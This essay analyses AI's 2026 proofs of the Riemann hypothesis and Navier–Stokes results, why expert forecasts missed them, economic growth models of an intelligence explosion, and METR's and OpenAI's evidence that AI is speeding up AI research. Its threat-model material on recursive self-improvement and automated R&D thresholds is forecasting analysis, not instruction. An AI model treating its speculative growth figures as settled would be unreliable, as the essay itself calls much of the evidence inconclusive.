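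This mistake accounts for only a minority of the surprises. Counterexamples made up 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%. The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP both turned out as specialists expected, so they misjudged only the date.

### Combining distant fields

Tao said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Going by Alpöge's account, Tao was right. The proof adapts a method from a simpler setting, in which curves over finite number systems replace the whole numbers. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis in that setting in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov later found an easier proof.

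Stepanov's idea was to bound the number N of points on a curve by building a function that is zero at every one of them, m times over. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so

mN ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m

A good bound needs a large m. To show that a function is zero m times over at a point, one takes its derivatives. The analogy had been stuck because whole numbers have nothing that obviously corresponds to a derivative.

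Alpöge recognised one of OpenAI's October arguments as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. He and Claude then searched the theory of automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions, for a substitute for the repeats. They used theta lifts, operations that carry such a function from one group of symmetries to another. Each lift replaced one repeat, and Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum of length X. Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November.

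He also admits he has little mastery of the kind of automorphic forms that the proof uses. Learning one such field well takes years, so few people know any given pair of fields, and a connection between the two can go unnoticed for a long time. A model trained on the literature of both doesn't have the same limitation. Specialists had correctly identified the obstacle, and their only mistake was about how long it would last.

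### Hundreds of years of attempts in four days

Ten thousand agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person works in 440 years. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's, and the agents must have duplicated some of each other's work. But no group of people could have made so many attempts in four days, and anyone forecasting from past years of human effort would not have accounted for that.

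Attempting many problems also makes a low success rate acceptable. Only about 9% of the problems posed for the October release led to a result. A mathematician who spent a year on each problem at those odds would wait almost 11 years, on average, for the first success. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, OpenAI spent $0.4 million to $4 million on all 4,000 problems, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result including the failed attempts.

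### Proofs that a computer can check

An AI that makes thousands of attempts also produces thousands of wrong proofs, and finding their mistakes by hand would take longer than writing them. Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean proof was about 17 million lines long, and the version he had written out as ordinary mathematics was more than 250,000 pages.

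The Lean community checked the proof within a day, as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes. The most delicate step was making sure that the code proved the right statement. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that number theorists had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

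Some forecasters had good reason to allow for a much slower process. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) required an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026, the median forecast, from only 17 people, was December 2035, which included time for peer review.

Not everything that happened in 2026 depended on automatic checking, as only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate. But without automatic checking, mathematicians might have argued about the Riemann proof for years.

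### Whether AI chose the easy problems

The 372 solved problems were probably among the easiest of the 4,000, and more than 90% of those posed had no result, not even a partial one. In April, Tao had warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI was solving the easiest problems and that people seldom reported its failures. OpenAI did disclose in October roughly how many problems it had posed. Epoch AI has gone further by choosing a set of open problems in advance and sorting them by significance, as *About FrontierMath* explains.

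Selection is a much weaker explanation for the Millennium problems, because the Clay Institute fixed its list 26 years earlier and AI solved two of the six that remained. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, accepted that people could reasonably have suspected selection in the earlier results, but argued that the Riemann hypothesis had been named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The number theorist Andrew Sutherland, for instance, told Scientific American in 2024 that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet".

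The hypothesis was, in a sense, easier than people thought. This doesn't excuse the forecasts, because their dates depended on judging how hard it would be to prove. It also raises the question of which other problems are easier than people think.

The opposite error is to assume that AI will soon solve every open problem. After the Riemann proof, the probability on a prediction market that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thought that 5% had been too low but that the jump was an overreaction. AI's successes in 2026 came from closely related models, so they are weaker evidence of further success than the same number of independent results would be. There may also be no existing method, like Stepanov's, that only needs adapting to resolve P versus NP.

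### How much of the work people did

Alpöge says he saw that two quite different ideas could be combined and led Claude to the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He had prepared for this problem since his student days, and someone without that background might not have known where to start.

The Navier–Stokes agents had less expert guidance. Several mathematicians coordinated them, but none contributed as a specialist in the subject. The agents could draw on earlier human research, though, and Awan (2026) asks in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* what counts as an AI discovery in such a case. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof, and in November they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results from its October release, so outsiders can't tell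 how much help the model had with the others.

How much this matters depends on which question a forecaster answered. Either Millennium result satisfies the LEAP question, which counted substantial assistance from AI. The Metaculus question required an AI to operate independently, and Alpöge's proof would fail that test even if a journal published it. The AI Impacts question falls between the two. Still, how much credit Alpöge deserves does not explain why a forecast of 2054 was wrong by 28 years.

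A human contribution could also mean that mathematicians would soon have solved the problem without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing an attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI for months before Alpöge's announcement. He says the 940-page manuscript still has several problems. If he can fix them, the forecasters underestimated what mathematicians could do, as well as what AI could do.

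Ordinary mathematicians mostly use AI as an assistant, and more of them are doing so. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

### Proving theorems and understanding them

The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that mathematicians do more than prove theorems. They also decide which questions to ask, invent definitions and explain why things are true. Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with a remark by the geometer Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs the residue of the work.

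The failed forecasts were still wrong despite this objection, because they were about solving problems. But the objection is a good reason not to treat the solutions as proof that AI can do everything a mathematician does. For example, Lean's checkers accept the Riemann proof, but nobody yet understands all of it, including Alpöge. He calls the release a single step and intends to spend time learning the argument and explaining it. Such understanding also has practical value. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that if mathematicians absorbed the ideas in all 372 October results, they could do many new things with them.

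The gap may not last, because AI can help with explanation too. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. It is unfinished and rests on thirteen statements that it does not prove. But nobody has an automatic test for a good explanation, so the methods that worked for proofs may work less well for explanations.

### Other fields with these features

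The same lesson applies to fields where attempts take little effort, a computer can recognise success, and the useful knowledge is spread across many specialities. These fields include programming when good tests exist, the design of faster algorithms, and parts of AI research, which is why Yudkowsky and Häggström worry about the proof for reasons unrelated to mathematics. In these fields, a specialist's feeling that a solution is decades away deserves much less weight than it did in 2024, particularly if it is based mostly on how long people have been stuck.

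Other fields share only some of these features. A model can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but doctors still need years to find out whether one of them helps patients. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast, tasks where success is partly a matter of taste. The events of 2026 are weak evidence against cautious forecasts about this kind of work.

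Codebreaking has all of these features. Anyone who claims to have a faster way to factor large numbers can demonstrate it by factoring some, and a computer can instantly check the answer by multiplying the factors. Herbst notes that bank transfers and secure websites depend on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved. People believe it is hard because brilliant mathematicians have looked for a fast method for decades and failed. Until November, they had the same kind of evidence about the Riemann hypothesis.

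## Why automated research would make past rates a poor guide

Most of the rates that forecasters rely on come from work done by people. The decades of failure that make factoring look hard were decades of human work, and Bergal's rate for open conjectures describes how much mathematicians got done in a year. If AI takes over much of the research, far more work may get done each year, and the old yearly rates may no longer apply.

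The full argument has four premises:

1. Past rates of progress reflect the effort of human researchers.
2. AI can multiply that effort.
3. The extra effort becomes progress, without scarce computing or slow experiments stopping it.
4. The returns to research effort do not fall faster than the effort grows.

Past rates of AI progress become a poor guide as soon as automation sharply increases research effort and the added effort speeds up progress. The returns to further research effort then determine whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down again.

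### A model of research that feeds on itself

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a more general form of the economic model with which Davidson justified counting research in percentage increases. By an intelligence explosion they mean AI speeding up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. Let A be the quality of AI software, such as how much a model can do with a fixed amount of computing, and let L be research effort. Then

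growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. It is usually below 1 because they duplicate each other's work, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

When people do the research, hiring and training determine research effort, L, and the model takes it as given. If L stays constant, growth slows as the level of technology, A, rises. Steady growth requires ever more researchers, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as L. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so technology grows by 1.25% a year when research effort grows by 4% a year.

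If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, L depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting L in proportion to A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A therefore makes the next one take 2^(β − λ) times as long. Progress accelerates only if λ/β, the usual measure of the returns to research effort, is greater than 1.

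| Who does the research | λ | β | λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | any | 0.5 | – | 41% longer |
| AI on fixed hardware | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 11% longer |
| AI on fixed hardware | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% as long |

Progress can speed up gradually even when the ratio is above 1. In the last row, software would have to become ten billion times better before progress went ten times as fast as at the start. Software might reach a physical limit first, and Chan and colleagues accept that such limits must eventually bring the ratio below 1.

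Past rates can mislead even when the ratio is below 1. With the values in the middle row, if automation suddenly multiplied research effort a thousandfold, progress would at first be 1000^0.35, or about 11, times as fast. Software would then double about 23 times before progress slowed to its original pace. There would be no explosion, but a forecast that extended the earlier trend would be badly wrong for years.

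### How much of past progress came from people

AI has improved partly because companies have trained models with far more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while better software has cut the amount needed for a given result about threefold a year. If most of the progress came from more computing power, extra researchers would matter less than the argument assumes.

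The two causes are also hard to separate. Analysts usually attribute to software any improvement that growth in computing doesn't explain, but some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is software quality and T is training computing. Once A exceeds T, better software stops helping. Researchers in this example would have looked productive in the past only because computing was growing too.

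Still, software does not have to explain everything for the old rates to fail. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon came from software. If AI made that part ten times as fast and left the rest alone, the total would grow

0.54 + 10 × 0.46 ≈ 5.1

times as fast. A horizon that had been doubling every 131 days would double about every 25. In mathematics the premise is safer, because people solved most old conjectures with little help from computers.

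The trend in AI also depended on rapidly growing human effort. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after ChatGPT came out, according to the figures Tadepalli uses. No company can keep that up for long, and the model implies that software progress would slow if hiring slowed and nothing made up for it. A forecaster who extends the trend in a straight line is therefore assuming that something, perhaps AI, will do the work of the researchers who aren't hired.

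### Whether AI multiplies research effort

Automation could give AI companies far more research labour than they have now. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, the computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million after allowing for uncertainty, whereas leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that AI has reached expert level and that an expert-level system needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

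Below that level, the work AI can't do limits the gain. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people took as long as before on the other 10%, the project would go at most ten times as fast. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, that models that write far more code than a person do not make researchers 100 times more productive. The models' weaker judgement still slows the work.

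Partial automation could also produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI agents to apple pickers who can reach only up to a certain height. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a discussion of their idea, points out that adding agents will bring diminishing returns if models cannot yet do the whole research job. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar example of two necessary processes whose computing requirements add up. If both need the same amount of computing and AI reduces one requirement to zero, the total only halves.

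Tadepalli takes this objection seriously. In the basic growth model, enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, but Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion therefore requires both that AI get cheaper to run on tasks it can already do and that the share of tasks only people can do shrink fast enough.

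The requirement that people's share of the work shrink fast enough is the easier one to meet. From the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that remained for people, so two doublings would leave about 16% of it. The central estimate for this requirement is 3.45, and any value above 1 meets it. This gives the premise some support, but it assumes that METR's tasks represent AI research and that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon. The estimate also extends the time-horizon trend, so the argument that other past rates will fail relies on this one continuing.

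### Scarce computing and slow experiments

Researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea in AI. If a million automated researchers were added but no new chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to use the existing ones. How much this matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

Economists often describe such a trade-off with the formula

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

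where K is computing for experiments, L is labour, and both equal 1 today. A negative ρ means that neither can fully replace the other. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and effort approaches (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives about the same figure, a 30-fold increase in the pace of software progress from an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI. For ρ = −1 the ceiling is only 2. A shortage of computing would prevent an explosion in both cases, but a 30-fold increase would still make every past rate useless while it lasted.

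Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how replaceable computing is from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between labour and computing from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Anything above 1 means extra labour can make up for scarce computing, and Davidson's ρ of −0.2 corresponds to 0.83. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments at the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing, since bigger models may need bigger tests. The estimate dropped to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

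Both results come from the same 27 yearly observations and assume that research computing was always one third of training computing. The data can't show which result is right.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) work out a middle case in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If computing accounts for about two thirds of research effort, a 1% rise in AI labour raises effort by only a third of 1%. With computing fixed, λ/β would then have to exceed 3, rather than 1, for progress to keep accelerating.

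The usual reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that companies already predict the results of large training runs from very small ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full scale were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests.

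Waiting is a separate problem, because the largest training runs can take three months or more. In the basic growth model, a ratio above 1 makes A infinite by a finite date. Ord shows that this requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink toward zero. In a toy example from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers whose work doubles computing speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. If each round took at least three months, there would be at most four doublings a year.

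That is still fast, and progress could be faster if each round brought a bigger gain than the last. Companies can also improve a model after its main training run, which shortens the wait between gains. Slow experiments are a strong argument against infinite growth, which few people expect, but a weaker argument against a large departure from past rates.

### Whether ideas run out faster than researchers multiply

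In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found, as Chan and colleagues summarise it, that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed much more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate. People often cite this as a reason to expect AI progress to fade, but the number of researchers in those fields did not rise automatically with each discovery. The pace of automated research would depend on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

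*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) concluded that automation could cause such an explosion. Tadepalli collected the report's estimate of the ratio along with others, including one by Davidson and Houlden for computer vision and one by Erdil and colleagues for chess programs.

| Field | Source | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
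|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.31 | – |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cost of running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several kinds of software | Forethought | – | 1–4 |

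AI software seems to have much better returns than the economy as a whole. Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. No central estimate exceeds 3, the level needed in Ho and Whitfill's middle case.

Ho and Whitfill distrust even their own highest figure. To measure effort on language models they counted published papers in that field, which leaves out ideas borrowed from elsewhere. They also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's spending on computing and its number of staff. The ratio is then the growth of software efficiency divided by the weighted growth of the two inputs:

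1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

So the estimate for language models can be above or below the threshold, depending on how one counts research. Ho and Whitfill also warn that economists built the model for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and that nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

The speed of an explosion also depends on λ itself, not only on the ratio. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. However, a λ of 1.40 means researchers working at the same time help each other more than they get in each other's way, which is the opposite of the usual assumption. With λ = 0.75 and the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes about 30 months.

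Cunningham and colleagues approach the question through the Epoch Capabilities Index. They put the return to research effort at about 1 and estimate that capability responds to better software with a strength of 6.5 on their scale. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive after a gain of 16 points. Even if that is true, and it is probably too high, it comes to

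4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

a point. By this rough calculation the feedback is not yet strong enough, but an average over 16 points would hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) says that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, so nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Tadepalli's simulations are similarly divided, with both requirements for an explosion holding in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The result varies greatly with the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Researchers' estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, and better measurements of it would do more to settle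 the question than better measurements of any other input.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) derives the same condition and also describes the evidence as inconclusive. It cites AI Impacts' survey, in which the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines being able to do every task.

### The years-without-success formula with more research in each year

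Davidson's formula for long periods of failure shows how much the amount of research in a year can matter. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and 64 failures, the chance of success in ten more ordinary years is

10/(300 + 64 + 10 − 1) ≈ 2.7%

If each of those years contains ten times the research effort, the ten years count as 100 trials, and the chance becomes

100/(300 + 64 + 100 − 1) ≈ 22%

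The past record and the prior are the same in both cases.

This version assumes that a year with ten times the effort is worth ten ordinary years, with no duplicated work and no exhausted ideas. Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done, which allows for diminishing returns. Under that definition, if research grows by 11% a year, as Davidson estimated for AI, the chance over ten years is about 5%. With ten times as much new research each year, it rises to about 13%.

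Both calculations require only a large increase in useful effort that lasts ten years. They do not require λ/β to be above 1, or any explosion. A sceptic who cites the long record of failure therefore has to argue that AI will not supply that effort, or that the effort will be wasted.

### Whether AI research resembles checkable mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that the effort will not be wasted. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

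Patel changed position largely because AI solved well-defined mathematical problems through persistence and by combining ideas from different fields. Patel agrees with Ord that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful new questions, but replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. Mathematicians also want more than solved conjectures, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can find out by trying it. The kind of work AI already does well should therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

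Patel's example is the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Its central idea, attention, was already known, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. The example benefits from hindsight, because it leaves out the other combinations of known ideas that looked promising in 2015 and would have failed. This would hardly matter if AI could test them all with little computing. A computer can check a proof conclusively, but a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so the comparison with mathematics depends on how much computing the tests need, which is still unsettled.

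Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part. AI can improve a score, Wu argued, but someone must first choose one that still measures the right thing when a system is optimized to raise it. Wu said most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into such measures, and into the data and practice tasks that go with them.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that good measures already exist, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. Patel added that methods developed for one measure often help with others. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, but both proved useful much more widely.

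Patel cited a study he had commissioned of training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But the data improved mainly through better filtering and artificial text, improvements that AI researchers can make without being experts in the subject matter.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI research has no checkable goals. It is less convincing about skills that nobody has learned to score, since when models designed AI evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could get faster and faster at improving algorithms while its broader, economically valuable abilities do not accelerate. Beren Millidge, another guest in Patel's September discussion, described a similar future, which he considered unlikely, where AI excels at everything people put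 into a benchmark but a gap remains between benchmarks and real work.

Patel agrees that today's models are narrow, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't be his video editor. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, when models improved at almost everything. If the gains are that broad again, past rates will be a poor guide to progress in video editing as well as mathematics. Otherwise, those rates could fail for test scores and proofs years before they fail for most jobs.

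## Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research

The growth model shows what would follow if AI multiplied research effort. By late 2026, there was some direct evidence that AI had begun to do so. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI published data in which its base models also suddenly began to improve much faster. People still disagree about how much of either speedup AI caused.

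### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on records that AI companies rarely show to outsiders. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal figures on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, and did not ask to try unreleased ones.

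METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the day when most employees got access as its release date. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

| Estimate | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
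| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. The figure also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. The overall judgement of about two therefore rests partly on other evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

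METR gave two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Another possibility is that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then continued at the old pace. In early 2026 it introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its previous largest, Opus. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The slope still rose to 1.63 times its earlier value, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after Mythos became available. A jump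 may therefore explain part of the measured speed-up, but probably not all of it.

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since competitors would value a list of what worked, but the redactions leave outsiders relying heavily on METR's judgement. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and is not paid for its evaluations, which is some reassurance about its independence.

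The redactions also hid how close Anthropic thought it was to a twofold speed-up. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

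### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic was already adding computing power and staff before October 2025. Steady growth in either would have kept progress at the old rate, so they could explain the steeper slope only if they had started growing faster. METR compared training compute records with the capability trend and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

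The role of staff is less clear. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was not AI.

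METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without its help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, so 80% is too high for the year as a whole. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind it.

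Employees' own impressions are much less reliable. Staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and their average answer was that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised a similar staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and warned that people find such effects hard to judge. Even an accurate answer would not show how much faster the models were improving, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait weeks for the result.

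Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a more serious problem with the 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to *train* models, but researchers also need computing to test ideas. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

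If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles research computing, progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of that gain and computing 45%. By a rough calculation, AI's direct share of Anthropic's acceleration would then fall from 80% to 0.55 × 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also puts the share at less than half.

Whether this contradicts METR depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic added the computing only because AI had made it worth having, without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra computing, and the 80% figure could be right. The distinction between labour and computing still matters for what happens next, because a company can run more copies of a better model almost at once but has to obtain more chips each time it wants to double its experiments.

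### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led an estimated 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The rise is striking, but two data points are weak evidence of where it leads, and any forecast from them depends mostly on the choice of curve. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 50% in late February 2027 and 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027.

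Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. The share rises when Claude takes over experiments that people would have run, and those people can then do something else. But it also rises when Claude leads experiments that nobody would previously have bothered to run, even if the results are worth little.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the quality of the choices more directly, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent runs them, so programming skill does not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they matched the best experts only about three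 and a half months before reaching 2.3 times their efficiency.

This is the most relevant answer so far to the objection that models write code quickly but have poor research judgement. It also matters for the shortage of computing power, because a researcher who needs less than half as many experiments can do more with the same chips. But eight tasks are a small sample, and a test has to give results within a reasonable time, whereas deciding which problem a company should spend the next six months on gives much slower feedback.

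### A sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. At each step, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and its loss is

loss = −average of ln p

A model's loss, also called log-perplexity, would be 0.69 if it always gave the right token a probability of one half, and zero if it predicted every token perfectly. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of the company's own code.

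Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published loss figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures are natural logarithms, the yearly fall in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%. The usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because under them each further tenfold increase in computing reduces loss by a smaller amount.

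The ratio is so large partly because loss was barely falling before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. If loss had been falling by 0.05 a year over the earlier period, the same recent progress would have been a threefold speed-up instead of a sevenfold one.

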